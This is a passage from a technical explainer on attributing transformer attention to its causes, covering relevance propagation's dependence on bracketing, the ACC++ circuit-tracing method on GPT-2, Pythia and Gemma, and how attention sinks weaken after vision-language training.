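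Credits for input tokens do involve those rules. In all five Pythia models, the first occurrence of the repeated name got more credit for predicting that name than the second did, as expected if the second occurrence triggers suppression. The gap ranged from 25% to 81% of the total positive credit. The second occurrence had slightly positive credit in the 160M and 2.8B models and negative credit in the other three.

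### Relevance and the bracketing of a product

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes an output score backwards, using a fixed rule for each kind of operation. *AttnLRP* (2024) adds rules for transformers because the standard ones don't adequately cover the softmax or the multiplication of queries and keys. When two quantities are multiplied, its rule gives half of the relevance to each.

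You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove that the credits from this rule depend on how a product is bracketed. Their example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24:

| Computation | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the rule gives 12 to the third factor and 12 to the product of the other two, which then share it. In the second row, the first factor gets 12 and the other two share the remaining 12. The function, its output and its gradients are the same in both rows. From a baseline of zero, the Shapley value and integrated gradients give each factor 8 under either bracketing.

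A head without a softmax multiplies three factors, the queries, keys and values. Multiplying queries by keys first gives the values half of the relevance and the queries a quarter. Multiplying keys by values first swaps those two shares. You et al. trained two such networks to recognise handwritten digits, with shared weights so that they computed the same function. The AttnLRP credits for the pixels correlated at only 0.79 between the two networks, while those from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

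Despite this agreement, integrated gradients is not accurate by every standard. Its credits had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of deleting one pixel at a time, and AttnLRP's credits had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. A real head has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them, so the experiment does not measure how much the problem affects ordinary transformers.

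Dependence on bracketing is different from dependence on replacement order. In sequential replacement, the credits for a given order depend only on the function's outputs. AttnLRP replaces nothing, and its credits depend on which intermediate products a program computes to reach the output.

Averaging works less well here than it does for replacement orders. The average of the table's two rows is 9, 6 and 9, which still gives the middle factor less credit than the others. Getting 8 for each factor requires including a third bracketing, $(x_1x_3)x_2$, in the average. That is possible for numbers, but a head has no meaningful product of queries and values.

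Unpack's value branch has a related weakness, because it compares vectors before the head's output matrix has acted on them. If two components contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a value, each gets half of the branch's credit. Doubling the value's first entry through the value matrix and halving it again in the output matrix leaves the head's function unchanged, but the shares become 0.8 and 0.2. The query and key branches don't have this problem, since they divide the attention logit, which such rescaling doesn't change. The Shapley step in *Circuit Fingerprints* is also unaffected, because its eight payoffs depend only on the head's output.

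AttnLRP's softmax rule raises another difficulty for attention logits. If $R_j$ is the relevance that reaches the attention weight of key $j$, the rule gives that key's logit a relevance of

$$z_j\Big(R_j-a_j\sum_l R_l\Big).$$

The factor $z_j$ makes the result depend on the absolute size of the logit. For example, if two keys have logits 1 and 0, and their attention weights have relevances 1 and 0, the logits get relevances of 0.27 and 0. Adding 2 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the logits' relevances to 0.81 and −0.54. Shapley values and integrated gradients give no credit to a change that is equal for all keys.

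You et al. also tested a variant, CP-LRP, that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In BERT, a model that reads whole sentences at once, they compared each method's relevance scores with the effect of masking single words in film reviews. On short reviews, the average correlation rose from 0.22 with AttnLRP to 0.52 with CP-LRP, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, it barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.26. CP-LRP is thus better at finding the words that matter, but it gives the queries and keys no credit, so it can't explain why attention went to those words.

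## ACC++: tracing a circuit with integrated gradients on the attention weight

ACC++, which Franco and colleagues published in February 2026 and revised in May, identifies the upstream outputs that produced a single attention weight. CP-LRP, by contrast, treats attention weights as constants and follows the values. For one head and one pair of tokens, ACC++ ranks the logit terms by integrated gradients and removes the highest-ranked ones until most of the attention weight is gone. It then repeats this for the heads that supplied those terms. This produces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model.

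### The indirect object task

Most of the tests use indirect object identification, the names task from earlier sections. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The usual measure of performance is the output logit of the recipient's name minus the output logit of the giver's name.

The names in the prompts come in two orders. In ABBA prompts, such as the one above, the recipient's name (A) comes before the giver's (B). In BABA prompts, such as "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the giver's name comes first. In both, name mover heads attend from the final "to" to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. ACC++ should show what earlier components wrote at "to" and at the recipient's name that made a head attend from one to the other.

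### Directions from the query-key matrix

Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at the query position and $x_j$ the one at key position $j$. A singular value decomposition writes the head's query-key matrix as a sum of simple parts, which also splits the attention logit:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^\top,\qquad z_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_r (x\cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot x_j).$$

Each part is the product of the singular value $\sigma_r$, how far $x$ points along $u_r$, and how far $x_j$ points along $v_r$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts.

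Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that only a few of the 64 products seem to matter for a given pair of tokens. They took the largest set of products whose sum was zero or less and treated it as noise. Typically 20 or fewer products remained, and often only two or three. But small counts are weak evidence on their own, because the rule also produces them from random numbers. If the products were 64 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would leave about four.

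*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* gives a better reason to use these directions. In its toy model, tokens are sums of 20 features in ten dimensions, and the head learns to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. After training, the first pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 40 features that mattered to the head lined up with singular vectors.

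The alignment is exact only under certain conditions. If one feature pair matters, the paper proves that the query-side singular vector is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the relevant feature and the sum covers every feature that can occur at the query. This equals the direction of $x_1$ if the features spread evenly in all directions. But suppose there are only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first is the relevant one. The singular vector is then proportional to (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees from the relevant feature and perpendicular to the other one. It shows what the head reads, which is not quite the same as what an earlier component wrote.

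Singular vectors are also ambiguous when two singular values are equal, because applying the same rotation to the two left and two right singular vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. The larger toy run avoided this by giving its 20 feature pairs target logits that fell steadily from 26 to 7. In a real head with nearly equal singular values, a small change in the weights could produce quite different terms.

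Query and key biases and rotary position encoding don't fit into a single matrix per head, so Franco and colleagues move them into the token vectors before the decomposition. This requires the query and key matrices to have full rank. The matrices met this condition in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, where the ratio of largest to smallest singular value was always below 1,000.

### The contribution matrix

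A candidate in ACC++ is one upstream component paired with one direction. On the query side, the candidate for component $m$ and direction $r$ is the part of the component's output $o_m$ that lies along $u_r$. On the key side, it is the part along $v_r$ of what the component wrote at every key position. The candidate's contribution to the logit of key $j$ is

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{(u_r\cdot o_m)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\quad\text{(query side)},\qquad c_{i,j}=\frac{(x\cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot o_m^{(j)})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\quad\text{(key side)}.$$

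These numbers form a contribution matrix with one row per candidate and one column per key, so each row is a logit term. The rows on either side sum exactly to the head's attention logits. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), the upstream components are the token embedding, 108 heads and nine feed-forward layers. Combining each of these 118 components with 64 directions gives 7,552 candidates per side.

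The 7,552 query-side rows contain at most 64 distinct patterns across keys. All candidates that share a direction have the same pattern, because the pattern comes from $v_r\cdot x_j$, and they differ only in size and sign.

Pairing components with directions is one of the two main changes from the earlier method, ACC (attention-causal communication). *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced ACC, which first chose a set of directions and then looked for components that wrote into the space those directions span. ACC could therefore include a component that wrote only weakly along one of the directions, as long as its total across all of them was large.

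### Credits measured from uniform attention

The other change is that ACC++ works with the attention weight itself. Let $t$ be the target key and $d$ the number of positions the query can read. ACC++ scales the whole row of logits from zero up to its actual value and gives candidate $i$ the credit

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 a_t(\alpha)\Big(c_{i,t}-\sum_j a_j(\alpha)\,c_{i,j}\Big)d\alpha,\qquad a(\alpha)=\operatorname{softmax}(\alpha z).$$

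This is the integrated-gradients formula for logit terms with a baseline of zero logits. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

At $\alpha=0$ all logits are equal and every key has a weight of $1/d$, so the credits must sum to

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=a_t-\frac1d.$$

If a query can attend to 20 positions and its weight on the target is 0.742, the credits sum to 0.692, the difference from the uniform weight of 0.05. The credits don't explain why the weight is 0.742 on this prompt and, say, 0.3 on another.

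The candidate's row enters the formula only as a weighted sum, so the same calculation has a simpler form:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_j w_j\,c_{i,j},\qquad w_t=\int_0^1 a_t(1-a_t)\,d\alpha,\qquad w_j=-\int_0^1 a_t a_j\,d\alpha\quad(j\ne t).$$

The weights $w_j$ are the same for all candidates, so an analyst can compute them once and multiply them by the contribution matrix, even when there are thousands of candidates. A component's total credit over all its directions would therefore also be the same for any other complete set of perpendicular directions. The singular vectors affect only how the credit is divided within each component.

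Unlike ACC++, ACC used a linear substitute for the softmax. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define this substitute, relative attention, as the target's logit minus the plain average of the other logits. For three keys with logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first as target, relative attention gives the logits weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Integrated gradients gives 0.241, −0.149 and −0.091, or 1, −0.62 and −0.38 after rescaling. It therefore gives more credit for lowering the stronger competitor's logit than for lowering the weaker one's by the same amount.

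The query-side and key-side credits each sum to $a_t-1/d$, because each set accounts for the entire row of logits with the other side held fixed. Adding the two lists would count the difference from uniform attention twice. In the example, the total would be 1.384, although an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

One can still put both sides on a single list. If the query vector and the key vectors all grow from zero together, the logits grow as $\alpha^2 z$. A query-side candidate's row is then only $\alpha c_i$ at each point, since the keys have reached only a fraction $\alpha$ of their final size. Substituting $s=\alpha^2$ gives

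$$\int_0^1 \alpha\sum_j \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial z_j}\Big|_{\alpha^2 z}c_{i,j}\,d\alpha=\frac12\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial z_j}\Big|_{s z}c_{i,j}\,ds=\frac12\,\mathrm{IG}_i.$$

The same holds on the key side. Halving every ACC++ credit therefore gives a valid joint division between the two sides. The query and the keys always get equal totals because the baseline is zero, so the equality is not evidence about the head.

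### A path between two prompts

Franco and colleagues use only the uniform baseline. Extending the method to an attention shift between two prompts means replacing each contribution $c_i$ in the formula for the credits with its change, $c_i^1-c_i^0$, and the path from zero with a straight line between the two rows of logits. The credits then sum to the attention shift. The singular vectors come from the model's weights, so each candidate in one prompt has an exact counterpart in the other, but the key positions in the two prompts still have to correspond.

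A query-side row can change even if the component wrote the same vector in both prompts, because the row also depends on the keys. To separate the two causes, one can multiply each query-side change by the average of the old and new key vectors, and each key-side change by the average of the old and new query vectors. The results can then go in a single list that adds up exactly to the change in the logits.

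If we run ACC++ on each prompt and subtract the credits, the differences sum to the attention shift when both queries can read the same number of positions, but they can give credit to a candidate that never changed. Suppose there are two keys and the competitor's logit is 0. One candidate adds 2 to the target's logit in both prompts, and another adds 0 in the first prompt and 3 in the second. The target's weight rises from 0.881 to 0.993.

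| | Unchanged candidate | Changed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in the first prompt | 0.381 | 0 |
| Credit in the second prompt | 0.197 | 0.296 |
| Difference | −0.183 | 0.296 |
| Credit on the direct path | 0 | 0.113 |

Subtraction is equivalent to following a path from the first prompt to uniform attention and then to the second prompt. The unchanged candidate loses credit because it shares credit with another candidate for the increase in attention from uniform to the second prompt.

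### Removing candidates until the attention falls

After ranking the candidates, ACC++ removes them one at a time, starting with the one with the highest credit, and recomputes the attention weight after each removal. It stops when the weight falls below $k/d$. The removed candidates are the signals that enter the circuit. Removing all candidates would leave a weight of $1/d$, so the procedure always reaches the threshold if $k$ is above 1.

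Franco and colleagues chose $k$ by plotting the distribution of attention weights multiplied by $d$. In all their models, the curve bent somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5, where it changes from nearly uniform attention to a tail of concentrated attention. They set $k$ to 2.5 for the English names task and 1.5 for a multilingual version. For a query that can read 16 positions, these values give thresholds of 0.156 and 0.094. A lower $k$ requires more removals and gives a larger circuit. They leave a principled rule for choosing $k$ to future work.

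The procedure computes the credits once and keeps them fixed, although each removal changes the effect of the remaining candidates. An example with 20 keys and a threshold of 0.125 shows the consequences. Two candidates each add 2 to the target's logit. Another candidate adds 8 to the logit of a rival key, and a fourth subtracts 8 from it. All keys except the target therefore end with a logit of 0, and the target's weight is 0.742.

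| Candidate | Credit | Target's weight if only this candidate is removed |
|---|---|---|
| First +2 to target | 0.346 | 0.280 |
| Second +2 to target | 0.346 | 0.280 |
| −8 to rival | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| +8 to rival | −0.073 | 0.752 |

ACC++ would remove the two candidates that act on the target. The first removal lowers the weight by 0.462, to 0.280, and the second lowers it by 0.230, to 0.050, although each candidate's credit is 0.346. But the smallest sufficient set contains only the candidate that suppresses the rival. That candidate's credit is small because the two opposing contributions cancel everywhere along the path, so the rival never has much attention there.

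Recomputing the credits after the first removal would not help here, since the second +2 candidate would still rank highest. Measuring the actual drop from removing each candidate on its own would find the suppressor immediately, and it takes only one softmax per candidate if the contribution matrix is in memory. However, ranking candidates by this drop would place redundant ones low.

The stopping rule can also leave out a candidate that matters as much as one it includes. Suppose two candidates each add 5 to the target's logit, a third subtracts 5, and the other 19 keys have logits of 0. The target's weight is 0.887, and removing either of the first two lowers it to 0.05. ACC++ would stop after one removal, and an arbitrary tie-break would decide which of the two enters the circuit. Removing the selected signals is thus enough to break the attention, but those signals are not always enough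 to produce it.

### Recursion upstream

ACC++ builds a circuit by starting with the components that directly raise the output logit of interest. It analyses the attention of each head among them, then the attention of the heads that supplied the signals, and repeats this until no attention is left to explain.

A translation example in Gemma-2 2B shows where this process stops. The prompt gives an English sentence, "Mary gave me a book and a card", and then its French translation up to the article "une". The model predicts "carte" (card) with a probability of 0.99. Two heads that attend from "une" to the English word "card" appear in the circuit for "carte" but not in the circuit for the runner-up, "lettre". When Franco and colleagues removed the English sentence, the probability of "carte" fell to about 0.08. This is consistent with the model using the English word, although removing a whole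 sentence also changes much else.

The two heads supply about 19% of the direct contribution to the logit of "carte", and four feed-forward layers supply about two thirds. ACC++ records that a feed-forward layer wrote a signal but does not trace what caused it to do so, which leaves most of the direct contribution to this answer unexplained further upstream. The method explains attention, so it accounts for a model's answer only to the extent that the answer depends on attention.

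### Circuit sizes

ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC on the names task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, so a circuit of 205 nodes must include some heads more than once, for different pairs of tokens. Franco and colleagues report a 50% to 90% reduction in components, but in Pythia-160M the reduction is 38% on this task, 45% on comparing years and 48% on choosing pronouns. The reduction in edges is at least 50% in every case.

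Part of the difference comes from the stopping rules. ACC selects contributions that add up to all of the relative attention. Removing them leaves the target's logit equal to the average of the others, so its weight is at most $1/d$. ACC++ stops when the weight falls to $2.5/d$. If the target's logit is 4 and the other 19 keys have logits of 0, ACC has to account for all 4 units, while ACC++ can stop after removing just over 3. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the stopping rules, the more precise candidates or the use of the softmax.

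Smaller circuits would be worse if they left out known parts of the mechanism. Franco and colleagues compared the circuits with reference circuits from earlier research and found about the same precision and recall for ACC++ as for ACC. The reference circuits come mostly from patching experiments, so this is evidence that the methods agree, but it does not settle which extra components in the ACC circuits were spurious.

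A task may also have several small circuits. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) learned a gate for each attention head and found multiple sparse sub-circuits that were each sufficient for a task. They also found that a head's role depended on which other heads were active. A procedure that returns one small circuit per prompt does not show whether a different circuit would have worked as well.

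### Removing and strengthening the signals

ACC++ selects signals for their effect on attention weights, but those signals may not affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested whether they do by either removing or strengthening subsets of the selected signals on the names task. Both interventions often changed performance substantially, and both had much weaker effects when applied to random signals.

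The edits were also small. After the removals, the residual-stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length, so the removed part was about 14% as long as the whole vector. Edits of this size are unlikely to push the model into states it never normally reaches. They should also have little effect on the divisor of layer normalisation, which ACC++ has to treat as fixed.

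These results support the selection of signals more than the size of their credits. The experiments changed sets of signals and measured the model's answer, but did not check whether a signal with twice the credit of another had twice the effect on the attention weight.

### How many signals have a clear meaning

Franco and colleagues also tested whether a short description could capture what each signal responds to. A signal lies on one side of the attention computation, so they paired it with the direction on the other side that it interacts with most strongly. They then searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs that activated this combination most. One language model wrote a description from the top 40 examples. A second model received 20 of these examples mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description.

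A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the top examples significantly more often than the random ones, after a correction that keeps false discoveries to 5%. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The signals, more than 13,000 in each model, came from circuits for 100 prompts of the names task.

An imprecise description can pass the test. In GPT-2 small, the judge's median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.76 in an earlier study of sparse-autoencoder features. In Gemma-2 2B, the medians were 0.60 for accuracy, 0.80 for recall and 0.58 for precision. This recall and precision correspond to the judge accepting about 16 of the 20 top examples and 11 or 12 of the 20 random ones. Many descriptions are evidently broad enough to fit more than half of all random token pairs.

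### Different signals for the same head

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 prompts, made from 15 wordings and two name orders, ABBA and BABA. They then compared circuits by counting the combinations of edge and direction that two circuits shared. The circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, but did not clearly group by either in Gemma-2 2B. Because the threshold determines which signals enter a circuit, two prompts with nearly equal credits can get different circuits. These differences would not follow wording or name order, though, so they can't explain the groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

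One difference between the GPT-2 groups is in the input to head 9 of layer 9, a name mover. The head's combined query-side signals point in partly opposite directions in typical ABBA and BABA circuits. In the BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. In other texts, this signal is strongest mostly in code and formulas, such as on a "2" that follows a "1" or a "y" that follows an "x". An earlier head writes the same feature at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two words match. This cannot work in ABBA prompts, because the recipient's name comes first. There, the head relies on more general signals about repetition and sentence structure.

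In a multilingual version of the task, circuits in the model mGPT grouped first by template and then by language. The average distance between the circuits of two languages correlated with how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). Four languages give only six pairs, so Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

These comparisons are between sets of signals that each explain a difference from uniform attention. They show that the name mover uses different information in the two name orders, but not how much each signal contributes to the difference in the head's attention weight between two prompts. Measuring that would require integrating gradients along a path from one prompt to the other, with the keys matched by role because the recipient's name occupies different positions in ABBA and BABA prompts.

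## A shift between two models: attention sinks after vision-language training

Unlike two prompts, two versions of a model can be compared on the same text. Each key position in one version therefore has an exact counterpart in the other, and the attention shift shows how training changed a head. Researchers have measured such shifts for attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

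### Attention sinks

The sink is usually the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, that token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Its position in the text matters more than its meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models pre-trained with a fixed mask token at a chosen position. When the mask token was near the start, it drew attention away from the first token, but when it was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token was the sink.

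Researchers first noticed sinks when they tried to process long texts efficiently by keeping only a window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that predictions failed as soon as the first few tokens left the window, and that keeping four of them restored performance. One explanation is that a head attends to the sink when no other token is relevant, and another is that the model stores information there for later use. Sinks also persist in newer designs. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each head an extra learned logit to absorb spare attention, but the first token still acted as a sink in several heads.

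*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the model's sink to the combination of a learned query bias, the key weights, and the vector that the first layer writes at the first position. The average attention weight from later tokens to that position was 0.563. Removing the query bias lowered it to 0.251, zeroing the key weights for three dimensions lowered it to 0.367, and replacing the first position's encoding with the second's lowered it to 0.017. The three losses add up to 1.05, almost twice the original weight, so they can't serve as shares of the sink. Other architectures have sinks without a query bias, so the mechanism is not universal.

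### Text ability after vision training

Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a language model and training them together on images and text. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) studied why this can make the language model worse at text. They extracted the language part of each adapted model and compared it with a text-only reference model.

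The largest losses were on tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers follow instructions such as word limits, the six main adapted models scored 1.8 to 18.7 points below their references. One failure was to shorten the required phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". Scores on BoolQ and on MMLU, a test of knowledge, never fell by more than 2.3 points, and some rose. Further training on text alone did less damage. A long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its reference on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 9.6 points lower.

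Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to weakened sinks. They hypothesize that a strong sink absorbs attention that would otherwise spread over uninformative positions, and that this stabilizes attention to the tokens that matter for format.

### A bound on how far a sink can weaken

Their analysis uses two quantities. Let $s$ be the key that gets the most attention in the reference model, and let $\delta_j$ be the change in key $j$'s attention logit between the two models. The first quantity is the sink's log-odds in the reference model, and the second is the largest change in any other key's logit relative to the sink's:

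$$G=\log\frac{a_s}{1-a_s}=z_s-\log\sum_{j\ne s}e^{z_j},\qquad B=\max_{j\ne s}|\delta_j-\delta_s|.$$

Together they limit how far the sink can weaken. In the adapted model, the attention on all other keys, divided by the attention on the sink, is

$$\frac{1-a'_s}{a'_s}=\sum_{j\ne s}e^{z_j-z_s}\,e^{\delta_j-\delta_s}\le e^{B}\sum_{j\ne s}e^{z_j-z_s}=e^{B-G}.$$

Solving for the new weight gives

$$a'_s\ge\frac{1}{1+e^{B-G}}.$$

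The log-odds can therefore fall by at most $B$. They fall by exactly $B$ if every other key gains $B$ relative to the sink.

Choi and colleagues measured both quantities on 15 prompts and took medians over heads and query positions in roughly the last ten layers:

| Adapted model | Reference model | IFEval change | $G$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | 2.36 | 2.06 |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | 2.36 | 2.47 |
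| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | 1.18 | 5.01 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | 1.18 | 3.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | 1.44 | 2.53 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | −18.7 | 0.24 | 3.25 |

For a head with Qwen3-VL's median values, the bound guarantees the sink a weight of about 0.58. With Qwen2.5-VL's values it guarantees only 0.02, compared with the sink's weight of 0.76 in the reference model. But a low guarantee doesn't show that the sink collapsed. If a key with a millionth of the attention gains 5 in logit relative to the sink and nothing else changes, $B$ is 5, but the sink loses only about 0.0001 of its weight. $B$ would also be 5 if every other key's logit fell by 5 relative to the sink's, which would make the sink stronger.

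Choi and colleagues also measured attention to the first token in the adapted models. It was at least 0.70 in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but 0.03 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.00005 in InternVL3. InternVL3's figure may be so low partly because its sink is at a different token. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that InternVL3-8B's text sink was a newline in the system prompt, two positions after the first token, and that it received 62% of the question's attention. Their prompts contained images, so the two measurements are not directly comparable, but a low weight on the first token does not by itself show that a model has lost its sink.

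### Normalisation, prediction and repair

The two models with the smallest IFEval losses in the table share a reference model that normalises each head's queries and keys, dividing each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Choi and colleagues show why this could protect a sink. Without normalisation, the effect of a small weight change on a logit grows with the length of the incoming vectors, which are long at sink positions because a few of their entries are extremely large. Normalising each head separately cancels that length. Olmo-3 instead uses one divisor for all the heads in a layer, which can leave some heads with small logits and weak sinks. The reference models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

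The median of $G$ in the reference model, which Choi and colleagues call Sink Strength, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with IFEval change across the six pairs. Subtracting the median of $B$ lowered the correlation to 0.89, so information about the shift itself did not improve it. Across 17 pairs, Sink Strength alone had a correlation of 0.88, but it took only 12 distinct values because several pairs share a reference model.

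A training run on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, fits the hypothesis less well. During the first 1,000 steps of vision training, the IFEval score fell from 59.9 to 36.8 while Sink Strength rose from 0.41 to 0.54. By step 10,000, Sink Strength had fallen to 0.20, but IFEval had risen to 43.6. A matched text-only run ended with a Sink Strength of 0.58 and an IFEval score of 55.8. Vision training therefore ended with a weaker sink and worse instruction following than text-only training, but most of the decline in instruction following came before the sink weakened.

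The size of the weight changes does not explain the loss either. Random weight changes of the same relative size as those in Qwen2.5-VL lowered the IFEval score by 61 points, compared with 9.6 for the actual training.

Choi and colleagues tried two kinds of repair, and neither worked. They first added per-head normalisation to Qwen2.5-3B before vision training, but the model scored only 11 on IFEval at the first checkpoint and stayed behind the unmodified version throughout. They also tried seven ways of merging the adapted weights with those of the reference model. None restored the ability Qwen2.5-VL had lost, and all but the two mildest did substantial further damage. They suggest keeping updates to the query and key weights away from the sink's direction during training, but have not tested this.

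### Eight mixed runs

The measured $B$ combines several causes. A logit can change because the head's query weights changed, its key weights changed, or earlier layers now send the head different vectors. Shapley values could divide a sink's loss of attention among these three causes. Choi and colleagues do not make this calculation, so what follows is a possible application.

For one head and one text, an analyst would first run both models and store the vectors that reach the head at every position (the incoming states). The query weights, the key weights and the full set of incoming states can then each come from the old or the new model, which gives eight combinations, or mixed runs. Biases and normalisation scales come from the same model as the weights they act on. The attention weight on the sink in each run is the payoff in the three-player Shapley formula. With the states stored,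 each run requires computing only that head.

Only two of the eight runs occur in a real model: the one with everything old and the one with everything new. The other six combine parts that never occur together:

- Two runs take both sets of weights from one model and the states from the other.
- Four runs take the query weights from one model and the key weights from the other, with either set of states.

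Choi and colleagues' analysis of normalisation assumes that only the query and key weights change, but they measured $B$ with the states changed as well. Measuring $B$ in the run with both new sets of weights and the old states would remove that mismatch.

*TuCo* (2025) makes a similar comparison, defining the contribution of fine-tuning at a layer as the difference between the new and old layers' outputs for the same input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) does the same for feed-forward blocks. For attention, this difference would depend on whether the input came from the old or the new model, and a Shapley calculation would average over both.

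The four runs that separate query weights from key weights can also produce nonzero Shapley values when the head's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose training doubles a head's query weights and halves its key weights, in a model without query-key normalisation. Every logit stays the same, so the head behaves as before. But combining the new query weights with the old key weights doubles every logit, and the reverse combination halves them. If there are two keys, with old logits of 3 for the sink and 0 for its competitor, the sink's attention weight is 0.953 in both real models, 0.998 in the first mixed run and 0.818 in the second. The Shapley value is then +0.090 for the query weights and −0.090 for the key weights.

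Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so large changes of this kind may be rare, but the calculation cannot rule them out. Treating the two sets of weights as one player avoids the problem and leaves only four runs, two of which are real.

The credit for incoming states includes the effects of every change in earlier layers, including changes to the query and key weights of earlier heads. A large credit would show that the cause lies earlier in the model, but the analyst would have to repeat the calculation on earlier components to find it.

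The choice of payoff also matters, because attention can move from one sink to another. Zhang and colleagues found image tokens that act as sinks because their keys point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When they removed this shared component from the image tokens' keys in four models, the text sink's share of attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, but accuracy changed by at most three points. If the payoff were the weight of one sink, this would count as a large shift. Using the combined weight of all the sinks would largely avoid that.

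Over many heads and prompts, average credits still add up to the average shift, but medians, which Choi and colleagues report, need not.

### The order of calculation and the order of training

Suppose a sink has one competitor and its log-odds fall from 3 to −1 through two changes that each lower them by 2, regardless of order.

| Changes made | Sink's log-odds | Sink's weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.953 |
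| either one | 1 | 0.731 |
| both | −1 | 0.269 |

Whichever change is made first lowers the attention weight by 0.222, and the other then lowers it by 0.462. The Shapley value assigns each change a loss of 0.342. With a single competitor, the bound is exact here. For $G = 3$ and $B = 4$, the lowest possible weight is 0.269.

If training made one change early and the other late, the early change reduced attention by 0.222 when it happened and the late one by 0.462. This is consistent with the Shapley credits, which divide the difference between the two finished models and contain no information about when it arose. An equal division therefore does not mean that half the loss occurred in each phase. Likewise, a sequential calculation that switches the query weights first is not evidence that training changed them first.

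Training often has no such order either. In the second stage of the Qwen2.5-3B experiment, Choi and colleagues trained all the language model's weights together, so the query weights, key weights and incoming states could all change at every step.

With saved checkpoints, an analyst could divide the shift along the actual course of training by computing the credits between each checkpoint and the next, then adding them up for each cause. The totals would still equal the whole shift, but in the example they would be 0.222 and 0.462 if the two changes happened one after the other. With very frequent checkpoints, the result approaches integrated gradients along the path that training took, instead of along a straight line.

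This method would also record changes that later reverse. In the Qwen2.5-3B run, Sink Strength rose by 0.13 before it fell by 0.34, but a comparison of the first and last models shows only the net fall of 0.21. For released models, the checkpoints needed may not be public, and Choi and colleagues caution that a text-only reference model may not be the one from which vision training began. If it isn't, the credits would also include any other differences in how the two models were trained.

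## Testing an attribution by intervention

A credit such as the 0.431 for term A in the worked example is the result of a calculation. Researchers usually want to conclude more from it, for instance that the term makes the head attend where it does, or that the attention matters for the model's answer. There are four separate claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
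|---|---|
| The term accounts for a certain part of the shift | A recalculation: the terms must sum to the recorded logits and the credits to the shift, given a stated baseline, list of terms and rule |
| Removing the term changes the attention weight | A removal, first from the head's logits and then from the running model |
| The change in attention alters the model's output | An edit to this head's attention weights alone, followed by a run of the rest of the model |
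| The term carries the information the researcher names | A swap with a prompt in which only that information differs, and a check on new prompts |

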